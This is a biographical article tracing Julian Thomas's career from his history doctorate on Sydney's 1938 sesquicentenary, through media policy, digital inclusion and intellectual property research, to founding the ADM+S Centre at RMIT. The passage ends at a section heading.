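# Julian Thomas: from media historian to director of the ADM+S Centre

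## How did Julian Thomas move from history to media policy?

Julian Thomas is an Australian scholar of media and communications who trained as a historian. He directs the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre at RMIT University in Melbourne, where he is also a Distinguished Professor in the School of Media and Communication. His RMIT staff profile, *Julian Thomas*, lists his subjects as digital inclusion, automation and the "pasts and futures of new communications and computing technologies".

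Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of machines to make decisions or help people make them. It ranges from simple software that applies fixed rules, such as refusing a claim if the applicant earns more than a set amount, to artificial intelligence. The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the government body that funds university research outside medicine. A Centre of Excellence is a large ARC grant that pays for one research programme across several universities for about seven years.

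The Australian Research Council's *Social Sciences Week* profile of Thomas defines ADM more narrowly, as machines deciding "without human involvement", and lists cars, digital media platforms, medical diagnosis and government services as existing uses. The wider definition is more useful because a doctor who reads a machine's diagnosis may still make the final decision.

### History at the Australian National University

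Thomas studied history as an undergraduate at the Australian National University (ANU). Researchers were then starting to connect history with the young fields of media studies and cultural studies (the study of everyday and popular culture and the meanings people find in it). According to the Australian Research Council (ARC), this new work excited him and introduced him to the discipline he would later work in. Decades later, he told the ARC he was still interested in the history of new communications technologies.

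*Heroic history and public spectacle* (Thomas, 1991), a doctoral thesis from the same university, is a good example of that mixture. It examines the elaborate public spectacles that Sydney staged in 1938 for the 150th anniversary of white settlement. The university's repository gives the author's name and department but no biography, so it is an inference that this Julian Thomas is the media scholar. The evidence follows the description of his other early work.

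The anniversary fell on 26 January 1938, 150 years after Captain Arthur Phillip took formal possession of the colony of New South Wales. Almost one million people watched a parade in Sydney called the March of Nationhood, according to Menzies Virtual Museum's *Australian Events*. On the same day, Aboriginal activists held a Day of Mourning congress. Jack Patten, the president of the Aborigines' Progressive Association, described the conditions in which Aboriginal people lived and asked for full citizen rights, including old-age pensions. Australian Screen's *Australia’s 150th Anniversary Celebrations, Sydney (1938)* points out that the parade did not reflect Australia's convict history, even though the fleet it commemorated had brought convicts.

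"Heroic history" is the phrase Thomas uses for white colonisation as these spectacles represented it, and he separates two kinds:

- Visionary history is about singular individuals, notably Phillip, who foresaw white Australia before it existed.
- Pioneering history is about the experience of settlers on the frontier.

The first kind of story traces the nation to a founder's ideas, and the second to the work of many people on the land. Convicts fit awkwardly into either story, since they neither planned the colony nor chose to settle it. That may be partly why the parade left them out, although this conclusion is not in the thesis abstract.

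In the thesis, Thomas studied the displays' content, structure and organisation, the opposition to them, and their place among other representations of the past. A media scholar would ask much the same questions about a television series: who made it, what form it took, who objected, and what else the audience was seeing and reading at the time. It seems fair to call the thesis a study of public events as media, although this is a later reader's description and the word "media" does not occur in the abstract.

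K. S. (Ken) Inglis and A. W. Martin supervised the thesis. Inglis's interests closely matched its topic. The journal article *Ken Inglis* describes his keen interest in how people make national history and communicate it to a popular audience. His most lasting subject was the commemoration of Anzac, the Australian and New Zealand soldiers of the First World War, which he studied as a "civil religion". He was also general editor of a large collaborative history for the Australian bicentenary, the next major anniversary after the one in the thesis. He wrote about broadcasting too. In *Public Interest and Private Passion*, a chapter on Inglis and the national broadcaster, the ABC, Davis recalls that Inglis began his 521-page *This Is the ABC* with the radio voices of his own childhood. A doctoral student of his would have had a supervisor who wrote national history and treated radio and television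 as serious subjects, though how much this influenced Thomas is a guess.

### A book about historians

Four years later a Julian Thomas and the historian Stuart Macintyre edited *The discovery of Australian history, 1890-1939* (Macintyre and Thomas, 1995), a collection of essays on ten people who established Australian history as an academic discipline. Both editors contributed a chapter.

The book is more about the profession than about what the ten historians wrote. Resident Judge's *‘The Discovery of Australian History 1890-1939’ ed. Stuart Macintyre and Julian Thomas* (2010), a review on a history blog, describes how small that profession was. For decades each state had one university with one history professor, who lectured on every period, helped by one or two assistants. The University of Melbourne let a committee in England choose its professor. Most of the ten had studied in England,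 more often at Oxford than in London.

Records were also hard to get. G. C. Henderson of Adelaide spent five years trying to persuade the British Secretary of State for the Colonies to open government dispatches about South Australia. The Secretary refused general access to anything after 1837 and would consider only special cases. At home, the University of Melbourne hoped for state money for a separate chair in economics or political science, but the government wanted a professor whose views accorded with Australian traditions. The university would not agree and did not receive the money.

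Two of the ten went into policy work, as the Resident Judge review notes. Edward Shann, an economic historian in Western Australia, served on a sub-committee of the Australian Loan Council in the 1930s and later on a government committee on unemployment, and drew criticism for it. A. V. C. Melbourne of Queensland was heavily involved in imperial trade policy. Thomas would also be working for a government inquiry within about four years of the book.

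In their introduction, the editors wrote that the essays "resist the temptation to chart a clear line of historiographical progress", such as history turning from literature into science or the university steadily growing in prestige. They preferred to show people working within institutions that both helped and hindered them.

### Is it the same Julian Thomas?

No source states outright that the media scholar wrote the 1991 thesis or edited the 1995 book. The ARC's profile mentions only his undergraduate degree, and the publications listed in his contributor's note in the magazine *Griffith Review* include no work of Australian history. His name is also fairly common.

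Several details still suggest that the historian and the media scholar are the same person. The thesis came from the history department of the university where the media scholar had studied history. Its subject falls between history and the study of culture and media, where he says his interest began. The library record for the 1995 book gives the co-editor's year of birth as 1963, which is plausible for someone who finished a doctorate in 1991.

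Library catalogues contain a smaller clue. The French national library's record, BnF's *Julian Thomas*, clearly describes the media scholar. It places him at Swinburne University in 2006, and the earliest book it lists for him is from that year. But it links to a Library of Congress name record whose number starts with "n94", the prefix for records from 1994. If the link is right, American cataloguers had a file on him twelve years before that book and a year before the history volume was published. Catalogues sometimes confuse people with the same name, so the identification remains an inference, though it is very probably correct.

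### Griffith, RMIT and the Productivity Commission

There is little record of Thomas's work for most of the 1990s. Griffith Review's *Julian Thomas* lists three jobs he held before he joined Swinburne's Institute for Social Research in 2000. He was a senior researcher at the Australian Key Centre for Cultural and Media Policy at Griffith University, taught new media at RMIT, and worked on the staff of the Productivity Commission's broadcasting inquiry. The note doesn't date any of these jobs. The inquiry ran from 1999 to 2000, but the order of the other two jobs is uncertain.

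As its name indicates, the Key Centre dealt with culture and media as matters of policy. Thomas, a historian of public spectacle, moved from asking how a society represents itself to asking what rules and institutions should govern the means of doing so. The change shows in his publications, which, according to Griffith Review, include studies of intellectual property in new media, computer skills in Australian schools, and the future of local content rules for television, which require broadcasters to show a minimum amount of Australian programming.

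His third job was in government, as inquiry research manager, according to a text from the Australian Academy of the Humanities reproduced in AustLit, a database of Australian writing.

In March 1999 the federal Treasurer asked the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent adviser on economic policy, to review the country's broadcasting law and report within twelve months. Costello (1999), in *Legislation Review of the Broadcasting Services ACT 1992*, named four Acts for review. The main one was the Broadcasting Services Act 1992, including its 1998 amendments on the conversion to digital television. The others covered the transition to that Act and the licence fees for radio and television.

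The review took place because the government had undertaken, under the Competition Principles Agreement, to check its legislation for anti-competitive effects. The Productivity Commission's *Broadcasting* explains that the task was to find practical ways to improve competition and efficiency and promote consumers' interests. The government also instructed the Commission to balance the social, cultural and economic dimensions of the public interest and to take account of technological convergence. The laws that set up the two public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, were outside the Commission's remit.

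Convergence means that services which once needed separate technologies come to use the same ones. When sound, pictures and text travel as digital data, a television programme can arrive over the air, through a cable or over the internet. It is then hard to work out which rules apply to whom under a law that treats television, radio and telecommunications as separate industries.

The Productivity Commission's final report, *Broadcasting* (2000), has chapters on how to allocate and price the radio spectrum (the range of frequencies that broadcasters use), the change from analog to digital, barriers to new broadcasters, foreign ownership, and cross-media rules, which limit how far one owner can control several kinds of media. It also deals with Australian content quotas, sport on television, complaints and the regulation of online content.

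Three strands of its advice show the direction:

- **Competition.** The Commission wanted to dismantle the protections that the established television networks enjoyed. The advocacy paper *Australian TV* (2009), which argues the same case, quotes its warning that otherwise Australia's media and communications industries "will not realise their potential".
- **Ownership.** It advised against simply deregulating media ownership. Any loosening of the rules needed checks and safeguards against further concentration.
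- **Digital television.** It set out a new regulatory framework for the conversion from analog, together with changes to the licensing of spectrum.

The first two are more compatible than they may seem. If the law keeps new broadcasters out, mergers between existing owners leave the public with fewer independent voices, but they do less harm if newcomers can enter. A government therefore could not safely follow the advice on ownership without also following the advice on competition.

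The broadcasting regulator, the Australian Broadcasting Authority, had already welcomed parts of the draft. Its chairman, Flint (1999), wrote in *ABA Response to the Productivity Commission's Draft Report* that the draft covered the history of broadcasting and looked to a future based on converged delivery and competition principles. The government released the final report on 11 April 2000. Treasury's *Productivity Commission Report on Broadcasting* (2000) called it "informative and rigorous" and promised a response in due course. Four years later the government had still made no substantive response.

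The Commission, not Thomas, made these recommendations, though his title of research manager suggests that he organised the work behind them. The report's table of contents names an author for only one part, an appendix on Indigenous broadcasting by Michael Meadows, who came from the same Key Centre where Thomas had been a researcher. The history that Flint noticed in the draft would have suited a historian on the staff, but nothing shows who wrote it.

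### Why the media?

Thomas told the Australian Research Council that media are worth studying because people often use new technologies intensively in media and communications before those technologies appear elsewhere in the economy or society. Researchers who study digital media can therefore see early how a technology affects social and economic life. In his words, the media "give us a window into wider transformations across our social world".

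The pattern has exceptions. Banks used computers to score loan applicants long before streaming services used them to recommend films. What happens in the media also may not happen in the same way in a hospital or a welfare office, where a bad decision can do far more harm than a poor film recommendation. The argument gives researchers a good place to look first, but they still need to check the findings in each new setting.

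Thomas gave this explanation as director of ADM+S, about two decades after the inquiry, so it may be tidier than his thinking was at the time. But it fits what he had seen in 1999 and 2000, when digital technology was already unsettling the categories of a broadcasting law only seven years old.

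## What did he do at Swinburne University from 2000 to 2016?

Thomas joined the Institute for Social Research (ISR) at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne in 2000, as the broadcasting inquiry was ending. By 2002 he was running its Electronic Policy Project, according to the author's note in *Measuring Social Capital in a Networked Housing Estate* by Meredyth, Hopkins and colleagues. He later led the institute's media and communications programme, directed the institute from 2005 to 2016, and became Professor of Media and Communications. Griffith Review already calls him director in a note beside a 2004 essay, but the magazine may have updated the note later.

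The ISR studied housing, citizenship and social policy as well as media. One group of its researchers looked at how digital technology was affecting the economy, social inclusion, cultural policy and health. The institute was also Swinburne's part of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation, which Stuart Cunningham led and which spanned several universities. According to his Swinburne staff profile, Thomas was convenor of the Swinburne part.

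There is little record of Thomas's day-to-day work as director of the ISR, but it evidently included finding partners for his researchers. The acknowledgements of *Internet on the Outstation* (Rennie, Hogan and colleagues, 2016), a book he co-wrote, describe a conversation he had in 2009 with an old friend, Peter Taylor. Taylor ran the Centre for Appropriate Technology, an Aboriginal non-profit organisation in central Australia. Through that connection, Ellie Rennie, an ISR researcher living in Alice Springs, met the centre's staff and began a project that lasted for years and had several funders.

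Thomas's own research in the early 2000s continued the work of the broadcasting inquiry. He told the Australian Research Council (ARC) that governments had designed telephone and television systems partly to reach as many people as possible and to sustain Australian cultures. In his ARC projects, he studied how those social aims could survive when technology and markets changed.

### Australian Policy Online

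Much policy research never appears in an academic journal. Government departments, charities and think tanks publish reports on their own websites, where other researchers may not find them. The Productivity Commission's broadcasting report is one example.

Australian Policy Online (APO), an open online archive of research on public problems, began in 2002. Thomas told the ARC that many people outside universities wanted this research, and that more and more organisations outside universities were producing it. The web could connect the two groups. APO's users include academics, librarians, public servants, journalists and students.

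The archive has a page for each item. The page for *Wired high rise*, a conference paper by Meredyth, Thomas and colleagues, has a short summary, subject labels such as "Employment" and "Melbourne", a note that access is open, and a link to the paper. The page for the outstation book by Rennie and colleagues also includes a warning to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander readers that it may contain names or images of people who have died.

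Thomas has been responsible for APO's direction since it began, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities text in AustLit, and he chaired its management committee. Swinburne paid some of the running costs, and a series of ARC grants paid for new facilities. APO later became the Analysis and Policy Observatory. Another ARC grant funded work to connect it with other social science databases and add tools for analysing their contents.

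### Computers in the tower blocks

Atherton Gardens is a public housing estate of four high-rise towers in Fitzroy, an inner suburb of Melbourne. When Meredyth and colleagues began studying it, the estate had 800 flats, and its tenants came from more than 43 countries and spoke at least 36 languages. Eighty per cent of households received government income support.

In 1999 Infoxchange, a non-profit technology company, proposed to give every household a computer and connect all the flats to a local network. Residents would receive training, teach one another and eventually own and run the network. The roll-out lasted from 2001 to 2005, according to Hopkins's *Social capital, health and electronic community in public high-rise estates*. Infoxchange handed out 621 refurbished computers, as The Border Mail's *Tenant internet finds a home* reports.

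Thomas explained his interest in the scheme in an essay for Griffith Review (2004). Most such projects put shared computers in a library or community centre, but residents at Atherton Gardens owned the machines and could use them as they wished. The main aim was for residents to control their own network, and internet access was an extra benefit.

He also compared the scheme with the building of the estate. Around 1970 government engineers had replaced a supposed slum with modern towers, expecting better housing to produce a better community. Thomas thought the Infoxchange staff were in some ways their successors, technical experts with a "simple idea with complicated consequences". The idea for the network, like the idea for the towers, had not come from the residents.

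Some social workers considered computers irrelevant on an estate with drug dealing and run-down stairwells. One described the network as "space-age technology in a stone-age environment". Thomas answered that this remark almost conceded the point, because the old solutions had not worked. Their failure is a reason to try something new, but it doesn't show that computers would work better. Thomas wrote that nobody knew how the project would turn out, and asked who would end up owning and operating the network.

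The ISR's three-year study tried to measure the scheme's effect on social capital, meaning the networks, shared norms and trust that help people act together. Researchers distinguish "bonding" capital (strong ties within a small group) from "bridging" capital (weaker ties between groups). The team interviewed the organisers and held focus groups with just under 100 people on three estates. They surveyed about 200 Atherton Gardens residents before the network was complete, and planned to repeat the survey and compare the results with an estate that had no network.

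The focus groups showed strong support within some language and ethnic groups but little or no connection between them. The agencies behind the scheme hoped the network would bring neighbours together and prepare people for work, but residents who came to training mostly wanted to email family and friends, often overseas. The trainers had planned formal classes but eventually let people follow their own interests.

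This was a problem for the evaluation as well as the agencies. A study that counted only new contacts between neighbours would miss the benefit to a woman who could now write to her sister in Vietnam. Thomas similarly wrote in his essay that talk of social capital could understate ordinary benefits, such as helping children with their homework.

*Wired High Rise* (Meredyth, Thomas and colleagues, 2006) summarised the full three years of research. According to The Border Mail, the study contradicted sceptics who had predicted that computers would isolate residents further. Young people did homework on them, unemployed people looked for jobs, and the local network carried news of the estate. The newspaper gives no figures and does not mention the comparison estate. Its best story, about next-door neighbours, a Serb and a Croat, who first spoke after going online, comes from Infoxchange's founder,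 Andrew Mahar. The article is reasonable evidence that residents found the computers useful, but weaker evidence that the network changed relations between groups.

### A history of intellectual property

According to his contributor's note in Griffith Review, Thomas was writing a book about music piracy and the internet. No such book is among the four recent titles in the Wheeler Centre's 2016 biography of him, but two of them are on related subjects. One is a history of intellectual property law, and the other is about media businesses that operate outside the law or at its edges.

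*Fashioning Intellectual Property* (Richardson and Thomas, 2012) is a history of intellectual property, which includes copyright in books and pictures, patents on inventions, and trade marks. It covers Britain and other countries with the same legal tradition from 1789 to 1918. Megan Richardson is a law professor at the University of Melbourne, and the preface describes the pair as an "intellectual property lawyer and media historian".

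Richardson and Thomas disagreed with some earlier writers about how modern this law had become by the early twentieth century. They saw it as a loose set of strategies that were "never wholly complete, or successful, or coherent", and that people kept adapting as technology and trade changed, rather than a system that lawmakers had planned and completed. The press influenced the process because many of those arguing about the law were writers and editors with an interest in the result.

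Copyright is the clearest case. Professional authors wanted to control the sale of their work and protect their reputations, which publishers of cheap print threatened by printing private letters and unauthorised biographies. Authors first claimed a property right in unpublished writing. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the courts had developed a separate claim for breach of confidence, which later became a basis for privacy law. In *Prince Albert v Strange* (1849), for example, Queen Victoria's husband stopped a publisher from issuing a catalogue of the couple's private etchings.

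Newspapers also claimed copyright. In *Walter v Lane* (1900), the House of Lords decided that reporters for *The Times* had copyright in their reports of Lord Rosebery's speeches, although the words were Rosebery's. By rewarding the work of recording the speeches, the decision widened the idea of an author.

Writers compared the old, elitist patent system with the great international exhibitions, where the public could see new inventions for themselves. They supported the British patent reforms of the 1880s. They wrote much less about trade marks and advertising. Richardson and Thomas suggest this was perhaps because newspapers depended on advertisers' money. This is plausible, though writers may also have found trade marks less interesting than copyright, which affected their own income.

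Smartt (2012), in *Book Review*, called it "fascinating" to learn how the law came about and praised the human background to well-known cases. The review's abstract contains no substantial criticism. It describes both authors as law professors at Melbourne University, but Thomas was not one.

The book's library cataloguing data lists Thomas's year of birth as 1963, the same year recorded for the co-editor of the 1995 book on Australian historians. This is evidence that they are the same person, though both records may depend on a single catalogue file.

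### Media outside the rules

Thomas and the media scholar Ramon Lobato then wrote about businesses that the law does not fully reach. *The informal media economy* (Lobato and Thomas, 2015) covers pirated films, "grey market" imports and iPhones whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions. Lobato and Thomas argue that formal and informal media affect each other in every country, rich or poor.

According to Sigismondi's (2018) review, the book places media activities on a "spectrum of formality", from heavily regulated industries such as television to trade that no authority supervises, rather than simply dividing them between legal companies and pirates.

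One of their cases is the parallel importing of books. Suppose an Australian publisher has the local rights to a novel and charges $35 for it, while the American edition costs $20. A Melbourne bookseller buys 100 American copies and sells them for $28. The American publisher printed the books legally and pays the author a royalty, and the bookseller has a shop and pays tax. The sale is informal only because the local publisher did not agree to the import.

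Lobato and Thomas examine such activities under three headings, which apply to this example as follows:

- **Functions** are what informal activity does in a formal market. The bookseller gives readers a cheaper copy, or a title that the local publisher has not yet released.
- **Effects** are the changes that formal and informal markets cause in each other. The local publisher may cut its price or publish sooner, and may also have less money to spend on Australian authors.
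- **Controls** are ways of managing informal activity. A government can ban the imports, allow them, or allow them only when the local publisher is slow, as Australia decided to do in 1991.

If the government lifts a ban, the same 100 books in the same shop become ordinary stock. Whether a trade is informal therefore depends partly on what the law allows. *Fashioning Intellectual Property* had made a similar point about the nineteenth century.

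In the book, Lobato and Thomas question the belief, common in Silicon Valley, that companies which ignore regulation bring progress for everyone. They discuss the harm to workers who lack secure jobs or union protection, and they treat estimates of piracy losses as open to dispute.

Sigismondi found the framework convincing but thought some readers would want more about policy and business models that could last. The book does have a chapter on regulation, so the complaint about policy is best understood as a request for more advice on what governments should do, which is fair given Thomas's background in policy.

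### The internet in remote Aboriginal communities

The last book from his Swinburne years was again about computers in people's homes, this time on outstations, which are small Aboriginal communities on Aboriginal land where the families have ancestral ties. In 2010 more than 80 per cent of Australians over 14 were using the internet, but Rennie and colleagues found that six in ten adults in the three outstations they studied had never used it.

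Policy makers assumed that shared computer rooms suited these communities best, and only communities of more than 300 people could apply for funding. The researchers could find no evidence for that assumption, so they tried the alternative. They worked in three places in the Northern Territory: Kwale Kwale, 40 kilometres west of Alice Springs; Mungalawurru, 80 kilometres north-west of Tennant Creek; and Imangara, between the two towns. The smallest had 12 permanent residents and the largest about 100.

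After consulting the elders and interviewing 48 residents, the team supplied 20 computers with satellite internet. For two and a half years the connections were free, and the Centre for Appropriate Technology provided training and repairs. Researchers visited about every six weeks. They also studied two larger communities for comparison: Papunya, which had a successful computer room, and Ali Curung, which had mobile coverage. From the end of 2013 the outstation households could choose whether to pay for their own satellite service.

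Many did, and twelve households applied with the team's help. Paying the bills was then difficult because the internet company charged monthly, while wages and welfare payments arrived fortnightly and people often spent them quickly. About half the householders struggled to keep enough money in their accounts during the first six months. A grandmother, called Mary in the study, was paying for her whole family's internet use and owed $140 by the time the researchers returned. The company offered a prepaid plan, but customers had to buy six months at once.

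The results also contradicted the assumption about sharing. People wanted to own their computers and mostly kept them within the family. Shared rooms could also exclude people, because one family group might dominate the space while relatives who had to avoid each other under customary rules stayed away.

In the 2011 census, at least 40 per cent of Indigenous households in remote areas and towns with mobile coverage had an internet connection. In areas without coverage, the figure was 4 per cent, or 7 per cent if three areas with patchy reception were included. In Ali Curung, people paid for prepaid mobile internet even though satellite plans were cheaper. Since many of these communities had similar incomes and living conditions, the researchers concluded that poverty and social exclusion do not necessarily cause digital exclusion, and that the way companies sell internet access also matters.

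Coverage may explain only part of the gap in the census comparison, because mobile towers tended to go to larger communities, which also had more services and perhaps more people with computer experience. But the difference is very large, and the billing problems on the outstations are a good reason for people to prefer prepaid mobile plans to satellite contracts.

The researchers cautioned that the trial was too small for reliable predictions, and that their regular help had made home internet easier than it would otherwise have been. Residents used the internet to bank, check welfare payments, listen to music and shop, which saved some long trips to town but did not solve deeper disadvantage. By early 2016 very few of the desktop computers were still in use. The researchers recommended community Wi-Fi that residents could prepay for and an outside organisation would maintain.

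Swinburne University of Technology (2016) described the project as the first study of its kind to run for several years, and reported that a federal review of regional telecommunications had called it a "landmark study". Thomas was one of six authors, and the chapters are unsigned, so it is hard to separate his contribution from the others'. He kept working on the subject, leading the Australian Digital Inclusion Index from 2015 and later a larger study of remote communities, Mapping the Digital Gap.

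### Representing consumers

Thomas also represented consumers in two advisory groups. One was the Consumer Consultative Forum, a legally required committee of the national communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority. The other was a consumer roundtable for the chief executive of Telstra, the country's dominant telephone company. AustLit calls him a longstanding member of the forum, and The Conversation still listed him as a member of the Telstra roundtable after he moved to RMIT.

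The outstation research gave him practical problems to raise there, such as monthly bills that did not match people's paydays. In the same research, Rennie and colleagues criticised Telstra, writing that privatisation had strengthened the company's hold on the market because it both controlled the network and sold services to the public. None of the biographies gives the dates of his membership or the positions he took in either group.

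## How did he come to lead a national centre on automated decisions?

### The move to RMIT

Thomas moved from Swinburne to RMIT University, also in Melbourne, in 2016 or early 2017, though no source gives the date. He was still director at Swinburne when the Wheeler Centre described *Internet on the Outstation*, published in 2016, as his new book. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Prof Julian Thomas*, his directorship ended in 2016. The earliest student project listed under his supervision on his RMIT staff profile dates from 13 March 2017. Students sometimes change supervisors, so he may not have been there in March, but two more projects followed by September.

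He began at RMIT with two jobs. According to The Conversation, he directed the Technology, Communication and Policy Lab and the Social Change Enabling Capability Platform, a programme linking researchers across the university. He probably had both jobs by the middle of 2017, because a biography on the website of TelSoc, a telecommunications society, lists both but mentions only the 2016 edition of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index.

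The Lab was part of RMIT's Digital Ethnography Research Centre. Ethnographers study how people live by spending time with them, much as the outstation researchers did on their regular visits. RMIT University says the research centre studies how people experience digital settings, workplaces, policy and platforms. There is little record of what the Lab itself did.

Thomas also held two outside positions that would have been useful for planning a large grant application. He belonged to the ARC College of Experts, whose members assess applications for ARC funding, and to the advisory board of the Digital Media Research Centre at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), which later became one of the universities in ADM+S.

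### The Social Change platform

Universities usually group researchers by subject, so an economist and an engineer interested in the same problem may never meet. RMIT had eight Enabling Capability Platforms that cut across those groups, including Urban Futures, Advanced Materials, and Information and Systems (Engineering).

Thomas's platform brought together over 430 researchers in fields such as sociology, law, economics, architecture and social work, according to RMIT University's *Social Change Enabling Capability Platform*, an undated brochure from his time as director. The platform also gave governments, companies and charities a single point of contact for working with them. The brochure calls the researchers "affiliates", which suggests that Thomas coordinated their work rather than managing them directly.

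RMIT had internal funds for projects under the platforms, and the brochure describes two:

- **Disability.** Researchers worked with a local government, a service provider and about 100 residents with disabilities to design and test more inclusive community spaces. The project was a response to the new National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support.
- **Digital Footscray.** Researchers from the Digital Ethnography Research Centre spent six months in a shared workspace in Footscray, a suburb of Melbourne, learning how local people and organisations used technology. Local organisations used the results for purposes such as improving access to public Wi-Fi for community centre clients.

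The second project closely resembles Thomas's earlier work at Atherton Gardens and on the outstations. The first is further from his own research and shows how much his responsibilities had grown.

The platform's four research priorities were health and social policy, migration and security, work, and the digital society and economy. Under the last of these, the brochure includes a question about the consequences of "automation and digital transformations in industry, government and everyday life". Automation was therefore already on the platform's agenda, along with digital inclusion and protecting users' digital rights.

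### Election to the Academy of the Humanities

In November 2017 the Australian Academy of the Humanities elected Thomas as a Fellow (FAHA). The Academy is the national body for subjects such as history, languages and philosophy, and it advises the government on them. Campus Morning Mail's *Joy prevails as the Academy of the Humanities announces a new president* lists him among the new Fellows under "culture, media, comms" and gives his university as RMIT. The Australian Historical Association's *Australian Academy of the Humanities* reports that the new president, the historian Joy Damousi, welcomed 23 Fellows on 20 November.

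The Australian Academy of the Humanities elects Fellows for the excellence and impact of their work. Each of its 11 sections covers a discipline or group of disciplines, and the head of each section coordinates its part of the election. According to its *Annual Report 2018–19*, the Academy elected 19 new Fellows in 2018, the year after Thomas's election, and had 628 by mid-2019, including honorary and overseas members.

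AustLit reproduces the Academy's description of Thomas, which appears to be his election citation or a text based on it. In it, the Academy calls him a leading scholar of the cultural and social aspects of new communications technologies, and praises his research on media piracy, digital inequalities and the relations between intellectual property and cultural policy. The Academy also credits him with a long record of leadership in bringing the communication of humanities and social science research online, and gives Australian Policy Online as the example.

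He studied what it calls "the role, and limits, of law and policy" and the "irregular and protracted nature" of digital change. His work on the outstations is a good example of both.

Two years before he won the grant for ADM+S, other scholars evidently knew him for his work on media, law and inequality. The description does not mention automation or artificial intelligence.

### When did he join the Academy's Council?

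The Fellows of the Australian Academy of the Humanities elect a Council from among themselves to set the Academy's direction, guide its policy and oversee its management. Thomas served on the Council, but two of his biographies probably give the wrong date for his election. The ADM+S Centre and the Academy's *Professor Julian Thomas FAHA*, a page for a 2023 event, both date it to 2017. RMIT's profile says only that he joined the Academy that year.

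Other documents from the time point to 2019:

- **2018–19:** The Academy's annual report lists the Council members before and after the election of November 2018. Thomas is in neither list.
- **November 2019:** The Academy elected four new Council members. The University of Sydney's *Sydney scholars receive honour for achievement in the humanities* (2019) names only its own, Duncan Ivison.
- **April 2020:** A biography of Thomas by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), a joint body of the country's four learned academies, calls him a member of the Council.
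- **November 2020:** The Academy's announcement of that year's election, reproduced in CAMD's *New AAH President Lesley Head to champion* (2020), names only Ingrid Piller as a new member.

Thomas was therefore almost certainly one of the four people elected in November 2019. The 2017 date probably comes from confusing his election to the Academy with his election to the Council. The Academy's event page repeats the ADM+S biography almost word for word, so the two are best treated as one source.

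The date he left the Council is less clear. Terms normally last three years, so a single term would have ended in November 2022. New members joined that month, and the University of Queensland's *UQ academics recognised by the Australian Academy of Humanities* (2022) names two of them. Thomas is missing from a version of the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Council* page written after the November 2023 election. This evidence is consistent with a single term from 2019 to 2022, but no source confirms it.

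### How the bid formed

Thomas later explained the origins of ADM+S for RMIT's page on his work with the platforms, by then renamed Enabling Impact Platforms. He said the Centre grew out of a series of discussions with the right people rather than a single large grant. The platforms put him in touch with colleagues who could develop a research programme on AI and ethical automation, and with others who worked on blockchain. He credited the whole platform programme, not just the part he directed, and spoke of "ripple effects" and "continuous conversations".

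A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, so that no single organisation controls it. It is relevant to automated decisions because it can store programs that act when certain conditions are met. For example, a farmer's insurance policy could pay out automatically if a weather station recorded less than 50 millimetres of rain in a season. This would save time because nobody would assess the claim, but a farmer near a faulty rain gauge might have no one to complain to.

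The RMIT page promotes the platforms, so it presents them as a success. It gives no dates and names none of the people who took part in the discussions. But the earlier brochure supports the account. It lists the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub among the Social Change platform's research centres, and mentions close work with the Information and Systems platform. Thomas would have met both kinds of specialist through his job.

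These contacts mattered because automation was fairly new to him as a research subject. The three student projects from 2017 on his RMIT profile concern research publishing, technology and domestic violence among Chinese immigrant women, and political struggles over the Russian internet, and none has automation in its title. He knew media history, regulation and digital inclusion, but the bid also needed people who understood how automated systems worked.

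The bid involved several universities, so discussions within RMIT can't fully explain it. The others included Swinburne, where Thomas had worked for sixteen years, and QUT, where he was on an advisory board. He probably used those connections, but there is no public account of how the other universities joined.

### The 2019 award

The federal education minister, Dan Tehan, announced the grant in October 2019. Technology Decisions' *Research centre to study ethical autonomous decision-making* (2019) reported that the grant was worth A$31.8 million and that Thomas would lead the centre, with RMIT as host. A Centre of Excellence usually runs for seven years, so the grant would come to about A$4.5 million a year.

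The participating universities and 22 partner organisations would provide another A$39.3 million in cash and in-kind support, bringing the total to A$71.1 million. The Centre could not spend the whole total, because in-kind support consists of contributions such as staff time, equipment or data. The report does not list the cash separately. The partners included companies and academic institutions in Australia, Europe, Asia and America.

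Technology Decisions reported that seven Australian universities were working with RMIT. RMIT University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* shows the logos of seven: Monash, Swinburne, QUT, Queensland, Sydney, UNSW and Western Sydney. Its text, however, refers to eight other universities, a figure that may mistakenly include RMIT.

The Centre's original design had four focus areas, in each of which machines were already making or influencing decisions:

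| Focus area | An example of an automated decision |
|---|---|
| News and media | Which stories appear at the top of a reader's feed |
| Transport | When a driverless car brakes |
| Social services | Whether a person qualifies for a payment |
| Health | Whether a scan needs a doctor's urgent attention |

The four areas match the existing uses of automation that the ARC lists in its profile of Thomas. News and media was his own field. Researchers could test his idea that the media change first by studying all four areas together. For example, they could check whether a problem with news recommendations also occurred in welfare decisions.

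### Why include the humanities?

According to RMIT's page, the centre brings together the humanities, social sciences and technological sciences because automation creates risks to human rights and welfare as well as large benefits. The page lists inequality, lower productivity and reduced economic security as dangers for the coming decade. Thomas made a similar argument when the government announced the grant, telling Technology Decisions that new systems threatened people's privacy, security and "welfare as citizens and consumers", and that the risks urgently needed more study.

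Suppose a welfare agency uses software to identify people it may have overpaid. A computer scientist can measure how often the software is wrong. A lawyer can ask whether the agency may legally demand money based on an estimate, and a social researcher can find out whether people understand the letter demanding repayment and can appeal. If the agency consults only the computer scientist, it may adopt software with a low error rate even though people wrongly accused of owing money have no practical way to object.

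The Academy of the Humanities was making the same case at the time. Its annual report for 2018–19 describes an ACOLA project on artificial intelligence that covered human rights, equal access to technology and the right to work, as well as technical questions. Before the federal election of May 2019, the Academy also called on the government to stop separating science and technology from the humanities and social sciences in policy.

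Relations between the humanities and the government were tense. In October 2018 it emerged that a former education minister, Simon Birmingham, had secretly vetoed 11 humanities projects that the ARC had recommended for funding. The Academy protested publicly. A year later, the government was funding a large centre under a humanities scholar, but Tehan justified it on practical grounds, promising "the best possible outcomes for society and industry". The grant shows that the government would support humanities research on an urgent public problem, but it is weaker evidence of support for the humanities in general.

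The argument for mixing disciplines is convincing, but the researchers may still not influence the systems they study, most of which belong to companies and governments. ADM+S tried to address this by including outside organisations as partners, which can give researchers access and put their advice into practice. Partners may also have a stake in the findings, so the Centre would need to protect its independence.

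### From award to opening

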